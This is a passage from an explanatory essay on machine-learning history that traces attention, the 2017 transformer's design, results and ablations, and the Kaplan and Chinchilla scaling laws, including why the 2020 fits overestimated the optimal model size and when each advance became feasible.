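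That makes the working system very useful, but not indispensable. Graves had built his soft window a year earlier for a different purpose, without starting from a translation network. Someone could also have designed the encoder, decoder and attention together. Encoder-decoder translation is therefore better classed as a soft prerequisite, and we have to look further back for the ready date.

The older ideas were available by 1997, when LSTM was published and Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco described a neural translation network that Bahdanau and colleagues list among the forerunners of their approach. Data was probably not the obstacle in the last few years before attention, since Luong and colleagues got a clear gain with 4.5 million sentence pairs, about a third as many as Google had used. Bahdanau thinks attention was inevitable once graphics cards were adequate. A small demonstration might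 have been possible sooner, because Graves's handwriting network had about 3.7 million weights, fewer than the Montreal language model of 2003, but convincing results on translation required much more computation.

The main Montreal result was produced on a Quadro K6000, a card with roughly three times the peak speed of the GTX 580 from 2010. The 110-hour run would have taken about two weeks on the older card, whose smaller memory might also have required a smaller network. Training would have been slow but practical, and the nine-point gain was large enough that a weaker system could still have shown the same effect.

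On this estimate, the last hard prerequisite was a graphics card from about 2010, leaving a residual delay of around four years. For most of that time, hardly anyone was trying to translate whole sentences with recurrent networks. Cho recalls that by 2013 success in image and speech recognition had shown what deep networks could do, and the Montreal group then needed only about a year to go from choosing the problem to publishing the attention mechanism.

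## From attention to the transformer, 2015 to 2017

Attention helped translation networks cope with long sentences, but these networks were recurrent and still processed sentences one word at a time. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and six colleagues at Google, introduced the transformer, a design that kept attention but dropped the recurrent networks. The transformer translated better and trained faster than earlier systems. By 2018 it had begun to appear in most of the leading language-processing systems, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Attention Mechanisms and Transformers*.

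### Why recurrence was slow to train

Because each hidden state depends on the one before, a recurrent network can't start on the tenth word of a sentence until it has finished the ninth. A sentence of 50 words takes 50 steps, and backpropagation takes another 50 in reverse. Extra processors can make each step faster, but the steps still have to run in order.

Graphics processors also handle short steps inefficiently. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but involves only two million input numbers, so the processor can use each number a thousand times. Multiplying one of these matrices by a vector takes a million multiplications and uses each of its weights only once. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight researchers, said in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that a processor multiplying a matrix by a vector spends 99% of its time reading the weights from memory. A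 recurrent network does this kind of multiplication at every step when it works on a single sentence.

Processing many sentences at once helps because the network can use each weight once per sentence. But backpropagation needs the intermediate results from every step of every sentence, and these fill the memory. Shazeer told The Batch that this limited the size of the models and the length of the sequences they could process.

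Google had also begun building its own AI chips, called TPUs. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes them as machines for low-precision linear algebra that Google then wanted to exploit. Shazeer says in the same interview that "the algorithms are following the hardware". The published transformer experiments ran on Nvidia graphics cards, but these were also well suited to large matrix multiplications.

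### How the transformer works

The decoder in the Montreal network used attention to draw on the words of the source sentence, whereas in self-attention each word draws on the other words of its own sentence. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network must process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine which kind of bank is meant. Self-attention compares the two words directly and can give "river" a large weight in the new vector for "bank".

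The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it compares the query of "bank" with the key of every word in the sentence, turns the scores into weights, and averages the values using those weights. In the Montreal network, each annotation had served as both key and value. The full calculation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

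The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values for all positions. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Applying softmax to each row of these scores and multiplying the result by V gives weighted averages of the values. No position's output depends on another's, so a few large matrix multiplications can process the whole sentence.

Luong and colleagues had already used dot products as scores. The transformer also divides them by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in each key. The base model, the smaller of Vaswani and colleagues' two main models, has keys of 64 numbers, so it divides by 8. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of one, their dot product has a variance of 64 and a typical size of about 8.

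Suppose three words score 0, 8 and 16. If softmax is applied directly to these scores, the third word gets 99.97% of the weight. A small change in any score then has almost no effect on the weights, so the gradients in backpropagation are close to zero. Dividing the scores by 8 first gives 0, 1 and 2, and the weights become 9%, 24% and 67%, which training can easily adjust.

A single average blends everything it draws on, so the transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own learned matrices. The smaller model has eight heads that each produce 64 numbers, which it joins into a vector of 512 numbers and multiplies by another learned matrix. The eight heads together take about as much computation as one full-sized head.

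The encoder stacks six layers, each with self-attention followed by a small feed-forward network of rectified linear units that processes each position separately. The decoder also has six such layers, each with an extra attention step that draws on the encoder's output, much as the Montreal decoder did.

During training, the decoder receives the whole correct translation at once. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero, so the decoder can't use the words it is supposed to predict. This lets the network learn from all 50 words of a translation in one pass. When it translates a new sentence, however, it still has to produce one word at a time, because each word depends on those already chosen.

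Self-attention ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would give each word the same result. The transformer therefore adds a position encoding to each word's vector before the first layer:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the position in the sentence, and i numbers the pairs of entries in the vector. The first pair repeats about every six positions and the last only after roughly 60,000. For any fixed distance, a single linear transformation turns the encoding of any position into the encoding of the position that far ahead. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would help the network learn relative positions.

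### Path lengths and costs

Vaswani and colleagues compared layer types by the amount of arithmetic, the number of sequential steps, and the longest path between two positions. Long paths make it harder to learn how distant words affect each other. In the table, n is the number of positions, d the length of each vector, k the width of a convolutional filter, and r the number of neighbours that a restricted form of attention covers.

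| Layer | Arithmetic | Sequential steps | Longest path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attention | n²·d | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | n·d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k·n·d² | 1 | log_k(n) |
| Restricted self-attention | r·n·d | 1 | n/r |

These formulas describe how the quantities grow, leaving out constant factors. The logarithm applies to stacks of dilated convolutions, whose filters leave gaps between the positions they cover. With ordinary filters, the path length grows in proportion to n/k.

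For a sentence of 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, the formulas give 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for a recurrent layer. The two counts are equal at 512 positions, and at 5,000 self-attention needs about ten times as many operations as a recurrent layer. This was not a problem for translation, where sentences are short.

The comparison understates the transformer's arithmetic because it leaves out the feed-forward network and the learned matrices. In one encoder layer of the smaller model, these need about 157 million multiplications for a 50-word sentence, compared with 2.6 million for the scores and averages. An LSTM layer of the same width needs about 105 million. Since a transformer layer did no less arithmetic than an LSTM layer, the transformer probably trained faster mainly because it did the arithmetic in parallel.

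### The parts and their dates

Most of the transformer's parts came from work published in the preceding three years. Two entries below, decomposable attention and convolutional translation, are earlier systems that made the design more plausible.

| Component | Published | Contribution | Could the transformer have worked without it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | December 2014 | Sets a separate step size for each parameter | Probably, with an older method and worse results |
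| Subword tokens | August 2015 | Build rare words from common pieces | Yes, with a marker for unknown words |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | Add a layer's input to its output | Perhaps, with fewer layers or a substitute |
| Attention within one sequence | January 2016 | Relates the words of a sentence to each other | No, but it is part of the idea itself |
| Decomposable attention | June 2016 | Showed that attention could replace recurrence in one task | Yes |
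| Layer normalization | July 2016 | Keeps the values at each position in a steady range | Probably, with fewer layers or a substitute |
| Convolutional translation | October 2016 to May 2017 | Showed that translation did not need recurrence | Yes |

Adam uses running averages of each parameter's gradients and their squares to set the size of the next step. Byte-pair encoding builds subword tokens by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 such tokens for English and German. The Montreal group had used a marker for unknown words, which lowered its scores, but the benefit of attention was still visible.

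A residual connection adds a layer's input x to its output f(x), giving x + f(x). This gives the gradient a direct path back through the layers of a network, much as the sum in the LSTM memory cell does through the steps of a sequence. Layer normalization adjusts the numbers at each position to a standard average and spread before the next layer uses them.

Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata used attention within a single sentence in January 2016, but kept an LSTM. Five months later, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) removed the recurrence in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. Their network predicted whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. It matched words in the two sentences using attention, compared each matched pair separately, and added up the results. The basic version ignored word order. Their co-author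 Jakob Uszkoreit later proposed the transformer's central idea.

That version classified 86.3% of the test pairs correctly, the same as Cheng and colleagues' LSTM. It had 382,000 parameters and the LSTM had 3.4 million, not counting word vectors. Adding attention within each sentence raised accuracy to 86.8%. But both versions wrongly classified a sentence about horses pulling a carriage with a dog in it as implying that horses were riding in a carriage pulled by a dog. The experiment showed that attention could classify sentences without recurrence, but not whether it could also generate them that way.

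Meanwhile, researchers had shown that convolutional networks could translate without recurrence. Nal Kalchbrenner, who had helped build the whole-sentence translation network of 2013, presented ByteNet with colleagues in October 2016. Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook followed in May 2017 with ConvS2S, which scored higher than Google's recurrent translation system. Both networks could process all positions of a training sentence at once, but information still had to pass through several layers to get from one word to a distant one. The transformer did not need any component from either system.

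### Results and ablations

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on a machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics cards. The smaller model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours to train for 100,000 steps. The larger model, with 213 million parameters, took 3.5 days for 300,000 steps. The English-German data had about 4.5 million sentence pairs and the English-French data had 36 million. The compute figures below are estimates, calculated by multiplying training time by the number of cards and an assumed speed for each type of card.

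| System | English-German BLEU | English-French BLEU | FLOP, German | FLOP, French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S, several networks together | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, smaller | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
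| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The most impressive results are for German, where the smaller transformer beat every earlier system, including combinations of several networks, with about a third of the computation of a single ConvS2S network. The large model added another 1.1 points but used as much computation as Google's recurrent system, so it improved on that system only in quality.

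In English-to-French translation, the smaller model scored below every earlier single network in the table. The large model beat them all with less than a fifth of the training computation of the mixture of experts, a recurrent system that Shazeer and others had published in January. The large model's exact score is unclear, because Vaswani and colleagues give 41.8 in their abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. Even 41.0 beats every earlier single network, though not the combined ConvS2S networks.

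"Attention Is All You Need" also tested a transformer on parsing, the task of finding a sentence's grammatical structure. With only about 40,000 training sentences and little tuning, the model got an F1 score of 91.3, higher than a well-known specialised parser (90.4) but below the best comparable system (91.7). This was early evidence that the design was useful beyond translation.

Ablations are experiments that remove or change one part of a system to measure its effect. The group ran them on a separate set of English-German sentences, where the smaller model scored 25.8. The model scored 24.9 with one head instead of eight, and 25.4 with 32 heads. Shortening the keys from 64 numbers to 16 lowered the score to 25.1. The model scored 23.7 with two layers instead of six, and 24.6 without dropout.

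Replacing the sine and cosine encodings with learned position vectors barely changed the score, at 25.7, so those encodings were not essential. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less certain of its answers, was not essential either, since removing it lowered the score by only half a point. None of the ablations removed the residual connections, layer normalization, Adam or subword tokens, so there is no direct measurement of how much the first transformer depended on them.

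### How the group found the design

In a footnote, Vaswani and colleagues credit Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention and starting the effort to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Shazeer proposed the scaled dot product, the multiple heads and the position encoding. Niki Parmar built and tested "countless" variants, and Llion Jones wrote the initial code and tried further variants.

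Shazeer joined after the project had begun. He told The Batch that he was frustrated with how much computation LSTMs required when he heard colleagues in a hallway saying "Let's replace LSTMs with attention", and agreed at once. He also recalls wasting much of his first few years in deep learning on methods that could never have worked because they used computers inefficiently. That experience probably helped, since the scaled dot product relies on fast matrix multiplication, which the Montreal scoring network did not make full use of.

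Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez replaced the original code with a library called tensor2tensor. In a footnote, "Attention Is All You Need" credits this change with "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research". The smaller model trained in half a day on one machine, so the group could test a change overnight.

Some of the simplification came late. At a 2024 NVIDIA panel, Jones recalled that the group began removing pieces of the model to see how much worse it would become, and were surprised when it improved. The discovery that attention mattered most gave the paper its title. TIME reports that the group raced to meet a conference deadline and slept in the office.

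Vaswani started work on the transformer in 2016, according to Dawson (2023), in *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT*. The paper appeared in June 2017, so the project took between about six and seventeen months, depending on when in 2016 he began. Participants disagree about how ambitious it was. Vaswani says he wanted one model for every type of data, and Gomez told the NVIDIA panel that the project had this aim from the start. But Gomez also told TIME that those closest to the work were focused on translation and that he had no idea what was to come.

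### Trial and error or an obvious next step

*You Could've Invented Transformers*, a tutorial proposal on the writer Gwern's website, attributes the transformer to a huge amount of trial and error. Gwern thinks following the real sequence of events would be neither possible nor enlightening, and sketches an imaginary one instead. It goes from n-grams through word vectors, the Montreal language model and convolutions to self-attention. Each design solves a problem with the previous one, so the transformer looks obvious by the end.

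That route was not open to researchers in 2016 because it passes through dynamic convolutions (2019), whose filters change with the input, and MLP-Mixer (2021), which lets all positions interact through fixed learned weights. Gwern says that even with these intermediate steps, going from dynamic convolutions to queries, keys and values is the trickiest step in the sequence and isn't obvious.

The actual parts are better evidence that the design was obvious. Parikh and colleagues had already combined dot-product scores, attention within a sentence and a simple form of position information without recurrence. They had also pointed out that their method could process all the words in parallel. Someone who wanted to translate this way could take the encoder, decoder and output masking from existing translation research and stack several layers of attention. Uszkoreit knew the 2016 work because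 he had co-written it, and he needed no new theory to propose the next step.

But Gehring and colleagues at Facebook had access to nearly all the same publications and wanted to remove recurrence for much the same reason. They chose convolutions and published only a month before the Google group. If the transformer had been the obvious way to combine the parts, they would have been well placed to find it first. Replacing recurrence with something parallel seems to have been a natural goal by 2016. Self-attention was a less obvious replacement, and finding a version that beat the best existing systems took many experiments.

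### The ready date

The hardware and data needed to train the transformer were probably available by 2014. The English-German training set came from that year's translation contest, and Luong and colleagues used a set of about the same size in 2015. The smaller transformer trained on eight cards for 12 hours, or 96 card-hours, while the Montreal attention network took 110 hours on a single, slower card. Nvidia released the K40 card in late 2013. At the speeds that Vaswani and colleagues assume, eight K40s would have completed the transformer's run in about 31 hours, if the model fitted in their smaller memory. Sutskever's team used eight cards for ten days in 2014.

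The newer training techniques are harder to classify. In the ablations, cutting the transformer from six layers to two lowered its score by 2.1 points, about the margin by which the six-layer version beat ConvS2S in the main test. A shallow transformer might therefore have matched the best convolutional network of 2017, and would have needed residual connections and layer normalization less. Adam appeared only three months after attention, and Parikh and colleagues trained their much smaller network with an older method, Adagrad.

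Residual connections are the most doubtful case. Even a two-layer transformer passes its signals through ten successive attention or feed-forward blocks, and the tested version had a residual connection around each. Without these connections, someone would probably have had to adapt the LSTM's additive update for use between layers. That seems feasible, since the update had been known for years, so residual connections look like a soft prerequisite. If so, the last hard prerequisite was attention itself, published in September 2014.

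| Last hard prerequisite | Ready date | Residual delay to June 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | September 2014 | 2 years 9 months |
| Residual connections, if nothing could replace them | December 2015 | 1 year 6 months |
| Layer normalization, if nothing could replace it | July 2016 | 11 months |

If attention was the last hard prerequisite for the transformer, at least fifteen months of the delay between them passed before Vaswani started work. Researchers spent much of that time improving recurrent networks that used attention, which were still setting records in translation.

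## Language model scaling laws, from early learning curves to the Chinchilla correction

The transformer group trained a smaller and a larger model, and the larger one translated better. Two models are too few to predict how much better a model ten times larger would be. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that make such predictions possible. OpenAI published the best-known laws for language models in January 2020, along with advice on how to split a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. The advice was wrong, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a correction 26 months later.

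### Power laws and straight lines

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. If a language model's loss L follows a power law in its number of parameters N, then

L = k / N^α

where k and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Ten times as many parameters always divide the loss by 10^α, whatever the starting size. Taking logarithms gives log L = log k − α log N, which is a straight line with slope −α. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is therefore a straight line, and researchers can extend it to sizes nobody has trained.

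Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the OpenAI paper, estimated α at 0.076. Their formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | Loss | Logarithm of loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 million | 3.27 | 0.514 |
| 150 million | 2.74 | 0.438 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 0.362 |

The loss falls by 0.53 and then by only 0.44, but its logarithm falls by 0.076 each time.

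Nobody can predict every next word of a text, so the loss has a floor above zero and a straight line of this kind can't go on forever. Many scaling laws represent this floor by adding a constant to the power law, which makes the line flatten as the loss approaches it.

### Learning curves from 1993 to 2019

AT&T Bell Labs, where LeCun built his digit-reading networks, had a scheduling problem in the early 1990s. Training a new network on all 60,000 of its handwritten digits took three weeks. Comparing candidates on a small sample was risky, because the best network on 10,000 examples might fall behind on the full set. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, proposed measuring the error at several smaller sizes and extrapolating. With l training examples, they modelled the errors as

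E_test = a + b / l^α

E_train = a − b / l^α

Both errors approach the constant a. With a included, the plot would not be a straight line, but subtracting one error from the other removes it and leaves 2b / l^α. Adding the errors gives 2a. From three measurements of a modified version of LeCun's network, Cortes and colleagues predicted that its error on the full set would be less than half that of the original. They then trained it for three weeks, and the result agreed well with the prediction. Their formula related error only to the amount of data, for a network of fixed size.

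In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill trained four learning methods to pick the right word from sets such as "then" and "than". They worked at Microsoft and chose this task because they wanted a better grammar checker. Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label examples by hand, which is also true of next-word prediction. They used up to a billion words of training text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in text. They suggested that researchers reconsider how much effort they put into algorithms rather than data. But they didn't fit a formula to their results, and none of their methods was a deep network.

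Dario Amodei saw a similar pattern at the Chinese internet company Baidu, where he started working on speech recognition in late 2014. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he recalled that the networks kept improving as he made them larger, gave them more data and trained them longer, though he did not measure the effect precisely at the time. This is a memory from ten years later, but a published result supports the part about data. In Baidu's Deep Speech 2 (2016), which Amodei helped write, the error of a 68-million-parameter network fell as a power law as the amount of training speech grew.

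Other researchers at Baidu made the first broad measurements. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time, and the longest runs took six weeks. For each amount of data, the group searched for the model size that gave the lowest error. In all four fields, error fell as a power law of the amount of data, but the exponents were very different. The exponent was about 0.31 for image classification and 0.066 for word-level language models, so halving the error takes about nine times as much data for images and about 36,000 times as much for language.

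Hestness and colleagues found that a better network design lowered the line on a log-log plot of error against data but did not make it steeper. The best size for a word-predicting LSTM grew roughly as the 0.69 power of the amount of data, so the data had to grow faster than the model. They used up to 40% of a dataset of about a billion words. They gave separate formulas for error and model size, but none for dividing a compute budget between model size and data.

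Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula:

error = a / n^α + b / m^β + c

Here n is the amount of data, m the number of parameters and c the error floor. They added a correction for models too small to do much better than guessing. Using models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, they predicted the error at full size to within about 5% on ImageNet and on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, not counting word vectors, and was trained on 100 million words. The formula also had no term for compute.

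### OpenAI's laws and the compute budget

Amodei had moved to OpenAI by the time Kaplan and colleagues did their experiments, and he guided the project. The group trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion subword tokens. The network's shape mattered little. A six-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model. Size, data and compute mattered much more:

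L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each). Each formula applies when the other quantities do not limit performance. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6%.

A developer with a fixed budget can't double both. As in the Montreal model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

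C ≈ 6ND

with C now in FLOP. Doubling the model means halving the text. To find the best split, Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula for how the loss falls during training, and compared its predictions with the measured curves. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. Developers should therefore train very large models and stop long before the loss levels off. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

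### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In their most direct test, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. For every budget, final loss fell as model size increased, then rose once the models were so large that the budget covered too little text. The model size with the lowest loss grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. Another method, which used the lowest loss that any training curve reached at each level of compute, gave an exponent of 0.50.

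They also fitted a formula of the kind Rosenfeld and colleagues had used:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The best split follows from a little calculus. Replace D with C / 6N, so that only N can vary, and find where the loss stops falling. Call the exponents α and β and the numbers above them A and B. At the lowest point,

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

which means that a 1% larger model and 1% more text would lower the loss equally. Solving for N gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted exponents put this at 0.46, and if α and β were equal it would be exactly one half.

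| With 100 times the compute | Parameters | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 29 times as many | 3.5 times as many |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded to equal growth | 10 times as many | 10 times as many |

For the compute budgets of the time, growing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so GPT-3 used about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP to train. The same compute could therefore have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, on about a trillion tokens.

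| Split of GPT-3's budget | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan rule | 312 billion | 168 billion | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 20 |

The top row applies the Kaplan fit the way Hoffmann and colleagues did for a smaller budget. GPT-3 would have been even larger if OpenAI had followed its own rule exactly.

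### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had trained a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher, also on 300 billion tokens. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
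| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions, with five examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower on four. According to the fitted formula, the gain came from training on more text. Shrinking the model raises the size term from 0.05 to 0.08, but the extra text lowers the data term from 0.25 to 0.16, so the predicted loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94. Chinchilla also needs only about a quarter of the computation to produce each token.

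The comparison does not isolate the effect of the split. Chinchilla also used a newer version of the Adam training method and stored its weights more precisely, and these changes improved results in a test on a 680-million-parameter model. More training text also increases the chance that it includes the test questions. In a smaller, better-controlled experiment at 10^21 FLOP, the group trained a 4.74-billion-parameter model, as the Kaplan rule advised, and a 2.80-billion-parameter model, close to its own recommendation. Both had the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller model reached a lower loss.

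*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and found that the formula above fit it poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and DeepMind had rounded the published constants too heavily. DeepMind had also reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, which was far too narrow for a few hundred runs. In practice, the original fit implied training a 67-billion-parameter model on 4.1 trillion tokens, or about 60 per parameter. The refitted formula agreed with the other two methods, which strengthened the case for equal growth.

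Later work has kept the rule and refined the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the guidance holds up well. *Skaling* (2026) combined the Kaplan and Hoffmann formulas and cut the error from 0.77 to 0.41 within the range of one set of training runs, but the gain was small when extrapolating far beyond that range. Developers also use scaling laws as Cortes and colleagues intended. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

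### What went wrong in the 2020 measurements

Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings, the table of vectors that represents the vocabulary, out of their parameter counts because this made the curves cleaner. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but the table can hold most of a small model's parameters. One of their smallest models, with two layers and vectors of 128 numbers, had about 0.4 million parameters by their count, but the table for 50,257 tokens added another 6.4 million. Their 48-layer model had 1.47 billion parameters without the table and 1.56 billion with it. Their count therefore exaggerated the growth in model size, making the larger model about 3,750 times the size of the smaller one, compared with about 230 times by a full count.

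Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested this explanation without training large models. They used the Hoffmann formula to simulate 20 models in the Kaplan size range, excluded embeddings from the parameter counts, and fitted the optimal model size as a function of compute. The fitted exponent was close to 0.73, although the Hoffmann formula itself implies about 0.5.

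Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each parameter moves at every training step. Developers usually raise it gradually during a warmup and then lower it until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues gave nearly all their runs the same schedule, lasting about 131 billion tokens, and treated losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. But the learning rate was still high at that point, so a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached a lower loss.

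Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, recreated the 2020 set-up with real training runs. They first got an exponent close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a network processes between updates. They traced the gap between this and Hoffmann's exponent to three causes: the uncounted compute used by the output layer, a warmup that was too long for small models, and training settings that did not suit every model size. Correcting these brought the two exponents into agreement. Carefully lowering the learning rate turned out not to be essential, so DeepMind was at least partly wrong about why OpenAI's exponent was off, although its own exponent was right.

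The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10-million-parameter model needs only 200 million, so its training would have ended about an eighth of the way through the warmup. At a small compute budget, the larger candidates process the fewest tokens, so the long warmup hurt their results most and made the best model size look too small. Leaving out the embeddings had the same effect. Both mistakes lowered the small-budget end of the line relating best model size to compute. This made the line too steep, and extending it to GPT-3's scale magnified the error.

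### Whether cheap experiments could have caught it

Some of the warning signs had already been published. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found that data should grow faster than model size, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that their own result was the opposite. The two results were not fully comparable, because the Baidu group was looking for the best model for a given dataset rather than for a given compute budget, but the conflict still deserved a test.

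The 2020 paper also contains a formula for loss as a function of both parameters and data:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

Kaplan and colleagues used their formula for loss as a function of model size N and dataset size D to study overfitting. Combining it with the compute budget C = 6ND, as DeepMind later did with its own formula, gives an optimal model size that grows as C^0.56, much closer to C^0.5 than to the C^0.73 they recommended. This shortcut isn't strictly valid, because the training runs used to fit the formula could pass through the same text several times and so use more compute than 6ND. But it takes only a few lines of algebra, and it would have shown that the recommended model size depended heavily on which fitted curve one trusted.

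Kaplan and colleagues noticed one contradiction. If developers followed the rule for long enough, the predicted loss would fall below what the growing dataset could support. They put the crossing point at around 10^4 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, though these estimates could be off by a factor of about ten in either direction. They suggested that it might mark the point where transformers had learned all they reliably could from text. The estimated compute is only about 2.7 times that of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later.

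A group could have run a direct experiment by training ten model sizes at each of four budgets, 6 × 10^18, 2 × 10^19, 6 × 10^19 and 2 × 10^20 FLOP, with a suitable schedule for every run. The total would have been about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of GPT-3's budget and about the same as two or three full-length runs of the largest Kaplan model. Each run at the lowest budget would have taken about a day on the machine that trained the 2017 transformer. Between the lowest and highest budgets, the best size should grow about 13-fold under the Kaplan rule and six-fold under equal growth, a difference that forty runs should be enough to detect.

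A less systematic check could easily have missed the error, because at fixed compute, loss changes little near the best model size. The Kaplan group estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. For DeepMind's head-to-head test at 10^21 FLOP, the Hoffmann formula predicts a loss gap of only about 0.02. Kaplan and colleagues had measured differences of that size between runs that varied only in their random starting values.

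Kaplan et al. had also tested learning-rate schedules and found that the choice hardly mattered. But they used a 3-million-parameter model and compared losses at the end of full runs, so the test could not reveal the problem with reading losses partway through. They noted among their caveats that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs.

Meanwhile, the rule seemed to work, because larger models kept getting better and nobody published a smaller model trained with the same compute for comparison. Jurassic-1 and Gopher both trained on about 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG trained on 270 billion. A developer about to spend millions on a single run had good reason to copy an approach that had already worked.

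### Ready dates

The data-only law for language needed a large body of text and hardware fast enough to train many networks. Hestness and colleagues used the Billion Word collection, which dates from December 2013. Their fifty years of graphics-card time would have been harder to find then, but they spent most of it on larger runs and other fields, and the straight line was visible with far less data. The ready date is therefore about the end of 2013, and the residual delay is four years.

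The transformer was the last hard prerequisite for the Kaplan laws, because the laws describe transformers. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, which improved with size but were worse than transformers at predicting words late in a passage. Someone could have fitted a law to LSTMs earlier, but it would have been a poor guide to the models that followed. The training text and newer hardware were soft prerequisites, because other large collections of text existed and the hardware of 2017 could have trained a narrower range of model sizes.

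Everything the correction required was available when the mistake appeared. DeepMind used its own text collection and newer Google chips, but neither was necessary. Hoffmann and colleagues again got an exponent of 0.50 when they repeated the fixed-budget test on C4, a collection of web text from 2019.

| Advance | Last hard prerequisite | Ready date | Residual delay |
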